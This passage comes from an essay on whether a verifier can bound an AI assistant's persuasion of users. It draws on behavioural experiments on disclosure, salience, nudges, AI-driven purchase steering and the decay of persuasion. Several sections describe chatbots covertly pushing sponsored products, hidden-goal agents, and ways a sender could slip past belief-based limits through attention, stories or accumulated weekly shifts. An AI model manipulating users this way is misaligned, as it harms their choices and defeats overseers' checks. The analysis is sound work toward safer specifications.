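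Cai and Wang explain their results with a model of limited strategic reasoning called *level-k*. At the lowest level, senders tell the truth and receivers believe them. A sender at the next level expects to be believed, so he names the action he wants, the true number plus d. A receiver who expects this kind of lie subtracts d from the number he hears. Each person assumes the other is one step behind. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of their participants to such a type, and the mixture of types, with some random noise, reproduced the observed payoffs and correlations quite well.

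Level-k and cursed equilibrium lead to very different guarantees. At d = 4, a believer who hears "9" chooses 9, whereas a cursed receiver chooses a number between the correct response and 5, the average before any message. If the possible users include a believer, knowing about the sender's interest does not limit what she can come to believe. The system can lead her to believe anything it is allowed to assert, so the only protection is to restrict what it may assert.

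The level-k model also predicts that honest advice can do harm. A receiver who subtracts 4 from every message will respond to a truthful "7" with 3. Warning users that an assistant is biased may therefore mislead some of them if the assistant is accurate. A verifier that checks only for excessive trust would miss this harm.

### When receivers can see the rule

Fréchette and colleagues let receivers see the sender's policy in a laboratory experiment with 384 New York University students. An urn held two blue balls and one red one. The receiver won $2 for correctly guessing the colour of the ball that a computer drew, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Before the draw, the sender chose a policy, which set how often each message would follow each colour.

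In some sessions the settings always determined the message, so a Bayesian should rely on them. In others they did so only 20% of the time, and otherwise the sender could secretly choose a new rule after seeing the ball. In those sessions a Bayesian should guess blue even after a message that favours red, however informative the settings look, because senders who can change the rule will send that message for blue balls too.

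Receivers responded less to messages when the sender's settings were less likely to apply. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the probability of red after each message if the settings were binding, then compared receivers' guesses after messages above 50% with their guesses after messages below 50%. When the settings were binding, receivers guessed red 40 percentage points more often after the messages above 50%. When the settings applied only 20% of the time, the difference was 6 points. In sessions where senders could conceal the colour but not misstate it, the corresponding differences were 56 and 14 points.

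With binding settings, however, the difference for a Bayesian would have been 100 points. Most receivers consistently guessed red whenever its probability exceeded some threshold, but the threshold varied from person to person. A sender who talks to the same user repeatedly could learn that user's threshold and aim just above it.

Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information reached receivers by the correlation between the ball's colour and the receiver's guess. In theory, with binding settings, this correlation should be 0.50 whether or not senders can lie. Given the messages senders actually sent, Bayesian receivers would have achieved 0.34 when lying was possible and 0.77 when it was not. Real receivers achieved 0.22 and 0.68. Requiring verifiable messages therefore helped far more than the theory predicts, and the researchers see this as a new reason to make misreporting difficult.

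Part of that benefit depended on how the senders behaved. With binding settings and lying allowed, about a third of the rules senders chose conveyed almost nothing. These rules serve the sender poorly, because a Bayesian who learns nothing guesses blue. Fréchette and colleagues call these senders "commitment blind" because they act as if nobody could rely on their settings. Training an AI system to persuade would strongly discourage this mistake, so the experiment may understate how well a skilled sender could do against the same receivers.

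### Disclosure can change the advice

In practice, disclosure usually tells people that a source has an interest, but not how that interest affects what the source says. A client who learns that her adviser earns a commission still has to work out what this does to the advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested such disclosures in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of coins in jars seen briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who could look more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. In one condition, participants learned that their adviser gained from high estimates.

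Participants who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice, but not by enough. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed suggested higher values than advisers whose conflict stayed hidden, and the discount was too small to offset the difference. Disclosure therefore left participants with worse estimates and advisers with higher earnings. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more partly to counter the discount they expected, and partly because they felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

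Suppose a jar is worth $15. An adviser with a hidden conflict of interest says $19, and the participant believes him, so her estimate is $4 too high. If the conflict is disclosed, he says $23 and she takes off $2, so her estimate is $6 too high. She was right to lower his figure, but she would have needed to take off more than $4 for the disclosure to make her estimate more accurate.

An AI system could behave like these advisers without feeling morally licensed to do so. If developers add a sponsorship notice and then keep training the system on sales, stronger claims will earn more reward as long as users discount them too little. A test that adds the notice to the system's old messages would miss this shift toward stronger claims, so developers would have to test the notice with the messages the system produces after further training.

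### Users who notice the flattery

People who work out for themselves that a chatbot is flattering them do not always become more sceptical. Chandra and colleagues report that Eugene Torres, the accountant from the second section, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, as did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chat transcripts show that both men continued to spiral anyway.

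Chandra and colleagues also cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 in which some people who detected a chatbot's sycophancy took the chatbot less seriously, as they would a human yes-man. Others accepted its behaviour as valid or even desirable, and one participant described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

These reactions show that a user can know about a chatbot's bias without discounting what it says, whereas the informed user in the second section's simulation discounted agreement automatically. The reactions don't measure the effect of a warning, because people who notice flattery unaided may differ from those who have to be told about it.

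Flattery is also easier to excuse than sponsorship. A user may think the chatbot agrees with her because she is right, but she has no such reason to think a paid recommendation is sincere. Developers therefore can't infer from studies of flattery how users respond to a notice about a sponsor. To find out, they would have to show the notice to a random half of users and compare their beliefs with those of the other half, at several levels of bias.

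### Disclosing an interest or a policy

Suppose an assistant that earns commissions describes 90% of sound cars and 80% of faulty ones as sound. Its verdict that a car is sound has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or 1.125, so the car buyer from the first section should raise her probability that the car is sound from 25% to 27%. If she mistook the verdict for independent advice with a ratio of 3, she would raise it to 50%.

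The notice "This assistant earns a commission" doesn't contain either percentage, so she would have to work out how the commission affects the assistant's verdicts to get the correct ratio. The experiments on silence and cheap talk show that people often stop too early in this kind of reasoning. If the notice makes her treat the ratio as 1.8, she ends at 38%. That is much better than 50%, but she repeats the error with each new verdict, multiplying her odds by 1.6 times the correct ratio. The calculation in the fifth section then puts the limit on false certainty above 100% after ten messages for a user who starts at 50%.

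A notice could state the policy itself: "This assistant describes 90% of sound cars and 80% of faulty cars as sound." The developer can measure these figures by running the system on cars whose condition is known, which doesn't require a model of the user. The receivers in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues saw such figures and made real use of them, although they were still far from Bayesian after many rounds of practice. For open-ended conversation, the policy covers too many possible messages to print in full, and a summary would leave the user to guess the rest.

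Disclosure can therefore supply the knowledge that the Bayesian limits require, but only for narrow, repeated judgments such as this one. Even there, a verifier could not assume that users apply the figures correctly and would need a measured bound on how far they misapply them.

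## Can choices be changed while beliefs stay the same?

In a Bayesian observer model, a message can change what someone does only by changing what she believes. Real choices also depend on what people value and on which features of the options they are thinking about. A sender who directs someone's attention can therefore change her choice without changing her beliefs, and a specification that covers only beliefs would allow this.

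The car buyer from the first section buys if she thinks a car is more than 60% likely to be sound. Suppose she uses this threshold because a sound car would leave her $2,000 better off and a faulty one $3,000 worse off, so at 60% her expected gain and expected loss are both $1,200. A clean inspection report raises her estimate to 50%, and she doesn't buy. The assistant then talks at length about the comfortable seats and low fuel consumption, which she already knew about, and she starts giving the possible $3,000 loss only half its proper weight. This lowers her threshold to about 43%, so she buys. She still believes that the car has a 50% chance of being sound and that a faulty one would cost her $3,000.

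The limits in the second section also depend on the threshold. Under those limits, no assistant could sell this buyer more than 22% of the faulty cars she asks about. With a threshold of 43%, the limit rises to 44%. If she gives the loss less than 22% of its proper weight, she buys without any evidence that the car is sound.

### Two toasters and a third

*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) gives a simple model of how attention affects choices. In one example, a shopper finds a French wine for $20 and an Australian one for $10, and buys the Australian wine because the French one costs twice as much. At a restaurant, the same wines cost $60 and $50. The difference is still $10, but it now seems small, so he orders the French wine.

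In their model, a feature is *salient* if it stands out from the average of the options on display. If a product has level a of some feature and the average is ā, one measure of its salience is

|a − ā| / (a + ā)

Someone who gives quality and price equal weight values a product at its quality minus its price, both measured in dollars. A person affected by salience multiplies whichever of the two is more salient by 2/(1 + δ) and the other by 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 both weights are 1, so salience has no effect. At δ = 0.5 the weights are 4/3 and 2/3.

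Suppose a shopper with δ = 0.5 is choosing a toaster. The table shows how she values each one, first when an assistant shows her two toasters and then when it shows her three.

| Toaster | Worth to her | Price | Value with two on display | Value with three on display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 | $20 | 13 | 13 |
| Better | $75 | $30 | 10 | 80 |
| Deluxe | $78 | $40 | not shown | −1 |

With two toasters, price stands out more than quality for both, so she picks the basic one. Adding the deluxe toaster raises the average price to $30, exactly what the better toaster costs. The better toaster's price no longer stands out, but its quality is still above average, so she picks it. The jump from 10 to 80 is exaggerated because the weights in this model switch abruptly. But she knew the price and quality of both toasters all along, and those didn't change. Bordalo and colleagues cite experiments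 with a similar result, in which most people preferred a $20 toaster to a somewhat better one for $30 but switched to the $30 one when the experimenters added a slightly better one for $50.

Sellers already compete by drawing customers' attention to their own best features. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015) point out that Walmart advertises its low prices and Nordstrom its service. A shopping assistant has more control over attention than either store, because it decides which products a user sees and how much it says about each.

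### A tax that shoppers knew about

The best-known field evidence comes from Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*. Shelf prices at a Californian supermarket left out a 7.375% sales tax, which customers paid at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with other toiletries in the store and with toiletries in two other stores. A price rise equal to the tax would have cut sales by nearly as much, which suggests that most shoppers normally ignored the tax.

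Customers ignored the tax even though most knew about it. In a separate survey of 91 customers at the same store, 75% gave the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the median customer correctly identified whether the tax applied for seven out of eight products. Sales of taxable toiletries next to the tagged ones did not change significantly, and sales of the tagged products recovered once the tags were gone. If the tags had taught people about the tax, sales of the neighboring products should have fallen too, and sales of the tagged products should have stayed lower.

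The unusual tags may also have put some shoppers off. Chetty and colleagues therefore looked at beer sales in American states from 1970 to 2003. Some beer taxes are included in the shelf price, and others are added only at the till. On average, a tax that raised the shelf price by 1% reduced beer consumption by 0.84%, while an equal tax at the till reduced it by about 0.05%.

Whether these shoppers had a false belief depends on the question they are asked. The researchers showed students a photograph of the shelf and asked for the total bill for two products. With the ordinary tags, only 18% came within 25 cents of the right answer, compared with 75% with the new tags. A verifier would miss this error if it tested only whether users know the tax rate, but would find it if it tested what they expect to pay. The toaster shopper is a harder case because she would answer every question about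 prices correctly.

### Framing, defaults and the size of the effect

A *nudge* changes how a choice is set up without removing any options or changing their cost much. One kind is a *default*, the option people get if they do nothing. Another is *framing*, which presents the same facts differently. In an experiment that Bordalo and colleagues describe, people were more willing to travel ten minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than to save $5 on a $125 jacket.

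In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges, Stephanie Mertens and her colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 67%. This figure is not corrected for publication bias, as Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich*. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for it in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, and the average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study.

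| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise estimates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The last row matters most because a default can change a choice without giving anyone new information. It is also the least certain, since the corrected estimates for structure are compatible with anything from no effect to almost half a standard deviation.

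The correction is controversial. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The corrected models assume that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, which implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look the same if most nudges did very little and a few worked well. Data Colada objects to averaging such different interventions at all.

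For a guarantee, the spread of the effects matters more than their average. According to Replication Index, the true effects in Maier and colleagues' model have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If so, the best of twenty nudges picked at random would have an effect of about 0.6, enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 73%. A sender could achieve less than this if the nudges available for any one decision are more alike than those in the meta-analysis. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that researchers cannot reliably predict which nudges will work, but a system that tests different presentations on millions of users doesn't need to predict this.

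*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they are told about it, so disclosure offers little protection. But it also reports that susceptibility depends on whether the person already wanted the option, which suggests that it is harder to nudge people into things they don't want.

### AI systems that steer purchases

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

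| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no significant difference. Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

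The experiment shows that the chatbots changed choices, but not whether they did so by changing beliefs. Participants reported how confident they were that their book suited them, but the main results include no measure of what they believed about the books. The transcripts suggest that the chatbots influenced choices both by changing beliefs and in other ways. The openly persuasive chatbots made flattering claims that readers couldn't check, such as claims about a book's reception, 43 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Such claims can change beliefs. These chatbots also wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book and often gave the others a flat, minimal description. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the alternatives this way or added caveats about them. That could be an effect of attention, but a reader might also infer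 from a dull description that the book is dull. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask participants to rate each book's quality before they choose, and test whether people who give the same ratings still choose differently.

Participants could also swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction. I would draw a weaker conclusion, because most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Many of them may have been almost indifferent between the books, which would have made them easy to steer. The 61% figure may not carry over to larger decisions, such as choosing a mortgage.

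In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents with hidden goals led participants to rate the promoted options 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher than participants with a neutral agent did, and to rate the best options lower. These ratings don't separate beliefs from preferences either, because they depend on both what someone believes about an option and how much that matters to them. Akbulut and colleagues measured belief and behaviour separately, but their belief scale recorded participants' positions, not the probabilities they gave to particular facts.

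### Can a Bayesian model include attention?

Defenders of the Bayesian model can treat attention as a limited resource that people use sensibly, an idea called *rational inattention*. Chetty and colleagues calculate that a shopper who spends $1,000 on a product and ignores a 10% tax may lose only about $5, which might not justify the effort of thinking about the tax. They add that their data fit equally well with a theory in which visible cues simply trigger attention.

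In *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024), the receiver chooses how much effort to spend on the sender's information. With effort e, she updates by Bayes' rule with probability e and otherwise keeps her prior. The p/q limit still holds with this kind of inattention, because her beliefs still average to her prior, and the inattention even protects her. If the judge in the second section paid attention to the prosecutor's investigation only half the time, the prosecutor could get at most 30% of defendants convicted instead of 60%.

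Another defence is that people learn from what a sender chooses to mention or display. A shopper who sees three toasters may conclude that the middle one is what most people need. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that the standard economic explanation of such effects is that options carry information. On this view, the third toaster changes her belief about how much quality she needs, so a belief-based specification could cover it.

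An experiment in Conlon's *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (2025) is difficult to reconcile with either defence. Participants chose whether to buy imaginary goods with several features, and the experiment fixed how much each feature was worth to them. Telling participants the value of a desirable feature made them pay much more attention to it, even if they already knew the value and knew that the message had been assigned at random. Because the assignment was random, they couldn't have inferred from the message which feature mattered.

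In an earlier version of the paper, *Attention, Information, and Persuasion* (Conlon 2024), these messages also raised average demand for the goods. Suppose a feature is worth between $0 and $10, and $5 on average. A rationally inattentive buyer who doesn't look at the feature assumes it is worth $5, so telling her the true value raises her estimate for some goods, lowers it for others, and leaves the average unchanged. But if she had been leaving the feature out, as if it were worth nothing, telling her its value raises average demand. This also explains a paradox in Conlon's results. If she thinks a feature is worth $8 but isn't considering it, correctly telling her that it is worth only $6 can make her *more* likely to buy.

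A verifier could model attention directly instead of assuming that people use it rationally, but it would then need much more information. Rational inattention requires knowing how much effort attention takes for each user and how much she gains from it, which only she knows. The salience model requires δ and the set of options she is comparing, including any she remembers from elsewhere. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives each feature its own probability of being considered, so a product with ten features requires ten probabilities. This assumes that attention to one feature is independent of attention to the others. The paper gives a reason to doubt this, which is that someone who thinks about a cereal company's healthy image may be more likely to think about the sugar content too. Without independence, ten features require 1,023 probabilities,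 one fewer than the number of possible combinations.

These probabilities are also hard to measure. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) notes that researchers often have to infer attention from only people's choices and how often various stimuli appeared. The paper also allows for earlier information to interfere with later information, and the reverse, so the probabilities could change with every message in a conversation.

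### Beliefs, choices or both?

A specification could restrict changes in choices directly, but a ban on changing what people buy would rule out the supermarket's tax tags, which reminded shoppers of a real cost. The specification therefore needs a standard for good choices. Chetty and colleagues assume that people choose best when they are shown the full price, and they measure errors against those choices without having to explain why people ignore the tax. A developer could similarly compare the choices of people who have talked with an assistant to those of similar people who see the main features of every option in the same plain format.

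This comparison would catch the chatbots that promoted sponsored books, but even a plain list affects attention, and someone still has to decide which products belong on it. The toaster shopper picks the basic model from a plain list of two and the better one from a plain list of three. Adding the third toaster helps her, since the better toaster is worth $45 more to her than it costs and the basic one only $40 more.

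A specification needs to cover beliefs as well as choices, because a test of choices covers only the decisions it measures. A user who comes to believe something false about a fund may not act on that belief until years later.

The two kinds of limit can also be combined. If no message can change the relative weight of a user's possible gains and losses by more than a factor of W, her threshold odds can fall by at most that factor, so the limit on how often a sender can lead her into a bad purchase rises by at most the same factor. In the car example, W was 2 and the limit rose from 22% to 44%. This holds for a whole conversation only if W covers the total shift in attention. If each message can double the weight again, a sender can sell her any faulty car with three messages without changing her beliefs.

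## How long does persuasion last?

A Bayesian observer does not forget evidence. If a clean inspection report moves the belief of the car buyer in the first section to 50%, it stays there until she gets new evidence, even if that takes years. Real people usually drift back towards their earlier beliefs, sometimes within days, so a test on the day of a conversation may overstate its long-run effect. The test may also understate that effect, because people sometimes forget a warning sooner than the claim it was about, and because small effects can accumulate faster than they fade.

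### Advertisements, articles and stories

*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with about $2 million of real advertising for Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign. The researchers randomly chose when the advertisements would start in each media market and how many would run, and tracked opinion by telephone. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements aired. A week later, the effect was −0.17 points, which is close to zero.

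Newspaper opinion pieces have had longer-lasting effects than campaign advertisements. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports two experiments in which five articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect persisted for at least a month. This may be because an article gives readers arguments they can recall later, while a campaign advertisement mostly leaves an impression.

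A Bayesian could explain some fading, because old evidence becomes less informative about things that change. A year-old inspection report is a poor guide to a car's present condition. But some beliefs fade much too quickly for this to be the explanation. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared statistics, which summarise many cases, with stories about single cases. Within a day, the average impact on beliefs fell by 73% for statistics but only 32% for stories.

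This difference can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a statistic initially raises a reader's belief by 20 points and a story raises it by 10. If both effects fade at the average rates, a day later the statistic's effect is 5.4 points and the story's is 6.8. A Bayesian would normally learn more from the statistic, since it covers more cases, but the reader ends up relying more on the story. A sender who wants a lasting effect can exploit this by choosing a true but unrepresentative story.

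### Conversations with AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, based on a two-month follow-up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In an experiment with 29,560 British adults, AI models tried to persuade participants of a particular position in conversations averaging about nine minutes. One month later, participants who had talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o retained between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect.

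Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer. They first compared AI models with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and elite debaters, and found the models more persuasive than every group. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade on policy questions rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The effects are differences from a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic, on a scale from 0 to 100:

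| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect after 5 to 10 months | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not significant) | 5% |

The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and the estimate of 1.9 points is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Even so, it is larger than the 2025 result would suggest if the effect faded at a constant rate. Losing about 60% in a month implies a *half-life* (the time for half of the effect to disappear) of roughly three weeks. At that rate, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The two experiments used different models, but together they suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then much more slowly.

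These experiments give no sign that unfounded beliefs fade while well-founded ones last, a pattern that would have helped a verifier. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and in the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders made inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to question them, which should have made the effect fade faster. But the AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

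Other trials had shorter delays and mixed results. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The chats about Republicans increased warmth towards them, but most of the increase had gone when 924 of the participants returned a week later, leaving an effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

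By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a dialogue with an AI made participants more willing than a control group to admit they might be wrong. The experiment detected no decay in this difference after 14 days, but the confidence interval is wide enough that almost half of the difference could have disappeared. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the moral judgments of about 50 people had moved further in the chatbot's direction after two weeks than immediately after the conversation, with the index of persuasion rising from 0.087 to 0.158. Most of this increase also appeared in the control condition, where the index rose from −0.020 to 0.030, so the result is weak evidence that persuasion grows by itself.

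### When a message gains influence later

During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield tested an army propaganda film on American soldiers. The gap in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this growth over time the *sleeper effect*. Later researchers looked for it using messages that came with a *discounting cue*, a reason for distrust such as an unreliable source or a disclaimer.

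*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) describes three explanations of the effect. The first was that people forget the unreliable source but remember the message. But participants in early experiments could often still name the source, so Hovland and Weiss proposed that people remember both but stop connecting them, and the message comes to mind without the reason to distrust it. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues later argued that the message and the reason to distrust it act like two opposing messages, and that the effect appears if the reason to distrust loses its influence faster than the message does.

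Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets. The table shows the average change in agreement with the message between the first test and a later one, in standard deviations.

| What participants received | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| Message alone | −0.11 |
| No message | +0.08 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 |
| Message followed by a discounting cue, with participants able and motivated to think about it | +0.25 |

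Overall, agreement with distrusted messages grew no more than agreement among people who had received no message, so there was no general sleeper effect in the strict sense. It did grow more when the cue to distrust the message came after the message and participants were well placed to take in its arguments, because they cared about the issue, already knew about it, or saw the message more than once. The effect was also larger when the cue had initially cancelled more of the message's influence.

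Disclosure at the end of a conversation creates similar conditions. A user who asks an assistant about her pension is motivated to pay attention to its arguments, and if it then discloses a commission, she may discount the advice that day but not a month later. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The typical data set had 27 people who received a discounting cue, and the effect was clearest for disclaimers that called the message false. The delayed effect was weaker and less certain when people learned afterwards that the source was unreliable, which is closer to a commission notice.

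Warning labels raise the same problem. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* points out that someone who has seen a false article with a label may later see it again without one, so researchers should test whether the earlier label still works. People can also forget what they learned from a warning given in advance. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested such warnings after delays of up to about 30 days and reports that reminders help preserve the protection. A guarantee that relies on warnings therefore has to specify how often the system repeats them.

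### Putting forgetting into the model

A simple way to add forgetting to Bayes' rule is to let the exponent on each likelihood ratio shrink over time. If h is the half-life of a piece of evidence in weeks, then after t weeks

current odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(2^(−t/h))

The car buyer starts at odds of 1 to 3 and receives a report with a ratio of 3, which raises her belief to 50%. With a half-life of four weeks, the report counts as a ratio of only √3 after four weeks, and her belief has fallen to 37%. The conservative buyer in the fourth section, with β = 0.5, reached the same result. An experimenter who tested her only once, four weeks after the report, couldn't tell whether she had underreacted at first or forgotten since.

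If a disclaimer has a shorter half-life than the claim, the model also produces a sleeper effect. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and sees a claim with a ratio of 4, then a disclaimer with a ratio of 1/4. They cancel, so she is still at 50%. If the claim's half-life is eight weeks and the disclaimer's is two, she is at 65% four weeks later. After a year, she has forgotten both and is back at about 50%. Tests on the first day and a year later would both miss the effect.

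Forgetting also limits how far small shifts can accumulate. Suppose a specification allows a system to move a person's belief by at most 2 points a week, and each shift has a half-life of four weeks. A share of 2^(−1/4), or 84%, survives from one week to the next. If the system uses its full allowance every week, the total after many weeks is

2 + 2 × 0.84 + 2 × 0.84² + … = 2 / (1 − 0.84) ≈ 12.6 points

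(The last step uses the unrounded share.) The system can therefore hold the person about 12.6 points from where she began for as long as it keeps talking to her. She gets halfway there in the first four weeks. This calculation does not come from the studies above, and it assumes that shifts add up. The maximum would be 4 points with a half-life of one week and 76 points with a half-life of half a year.

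The same reasoning applies to the long conversations of earlier sections, where any weekly factor above 1 could eventually persuade the buyer. If persuasion has a half-life of four weeks, a system that multiplies her odds by k each week can never raise them by more than a factor of about k^6.3. She buys only if her odds rise by more than a factor of 4.5, so a system limited to a factor of 1.26 a week could not sell her a faulty car.

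This protection depends on every shift fading completely, and the 2026 follow-up gives reason to doubt that this happens. If 14% of each 2-point shift never fades and the rest has a half-life of four weeks, the person will be about 25 points from where she started after a year, and the distance will keep growing by almost 15 points a year. In an experiment that ran for only a month, this pattern could easily look like ordinary decay.

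Average decay can also hide differences between people. If participants retain half of an effect on average after four weeks, they may each have forgotten half of it, or half of them may have forgotten none of it and the rest all of it. In the second case, a weekly shift of 2 points would build up in half of the users until they reached the end of the scale.

It is unknown whether shifts add up across conversations. A second conversation might repeat arguments that the user already accepts and so add little, or it might refresh her memory of the first and slow the forgetting. Hackenburg and colleagues name the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help answer it, from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves.

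### Which time horizon should a guarantee name?

A belief that lasts only a day can still do permanent damage if the person acts on it that day. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation, but the charity still had the money from the first one. Likewise, an advertisement whose effect lasts a week can change a vote if it airs in the week of the election.

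The horizon should therefore run from the user's first contact with the system to the last decision her changed belief could affect. For a purchase she can't return, this may be a single afternoon, so a same-day test is appropriate. For a pension or a political opinion, it may be years. The specification should also measure change from the user's belief before the first conversation. If the starting point resets every week, a system can stay within a limit of 2 points a week while keeping her 12.6 points from her original belief.

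A test on the day of exposure can badly overstate or understate long-term effects. It would have overstated the effect remaining in the 2026 follow-up almost sevenfold, and it would understate the eventual effect in the example of weekly shifts more than sixfold. Developers could check for both errors by randomly assigning some users to months of normal use and others to a version that avoids the topic, and measuring beliefs several times during and after those months. No such trial can run as long as a pension, so for the remaining years a verifier would have to assume that any influence left at the last measurement never fades.

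## Can anyone measure the priors and likelihoods the model needs?

A verifier can record what an assistant told a user and ask her what she believed before and after. It can't observe how probable she thought the message was under each hypothesis, and without that likelihood nobody can tell whether she followed Bayes' rule. Suppose the car buyer from the first section says 25% before a clean inspection report and 40% after it, so her odds have doubled from 1:3 to 2:3. At least three different buyers would give these answers:

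- a Bayesian who thinks clean reports are twice as common for sound cars as for faulty ones
- a conservative buyer who knows that the ratio is 3 but gives it an exponent of 0.63 in Grether's rule
- a buyer who thinks the ratio is only 1.25 but wants the car, which multiplies her odds by another 1.6

The difference matters because the buyers may react differently to the next message. A compliment on a buyer's taste is no evidence about the car, so the first two buyers would ignore it, but it might make the third more confident that the car is sound.

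### Opposite reactions to the same evidence

Two people may both be Bayesians even if the same evidence moves their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both read one study finding that the death penalty deters crime and another finding that it doesn't.

Alice and Bob agree about how reliable studies are. If most experts are right about deterrence, a study finds the true answer 90% of the time. If most experts are wrong, their bias affects the research, so a study is equally likely to find either answer. Two studies therefore contradict each other 18% of the time if most experts are right and 50% of the time if most are wrong, so a contradiction is evidence that most experts are wrong.

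Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, and 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. For her, evidence against the experts is evidence for deterrence, so under Bayes' rule two studies raise her confidence in deterrence from 80% to 88%. Bob is 80% confident that the death penalty doesn't deter crime and that most experts think it does. The same two studies lower his confidence in deterrence from 20% to 12%.

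When two people agree on the likelihoods, the same evidence can move their beliefs in opposite directions only if its meaning also depends on another factor, such as the opinion of experts. When Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to three simple structures with such a factor, two simulated people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials.

Jern and colleagues offer the example as a possible explanation of the death penalty experiment in the fifth section. They offer a second explanation, in which Alice and Bob expect effects of different strengths and each treats the less expected study as a fluke. They don't claim that either is correct, only that the data can't rule them out. The first explanation is also compatible with the parallel movements that Guess and Coppock found, since two studies that agree would move Alice and Bob in the same direction.

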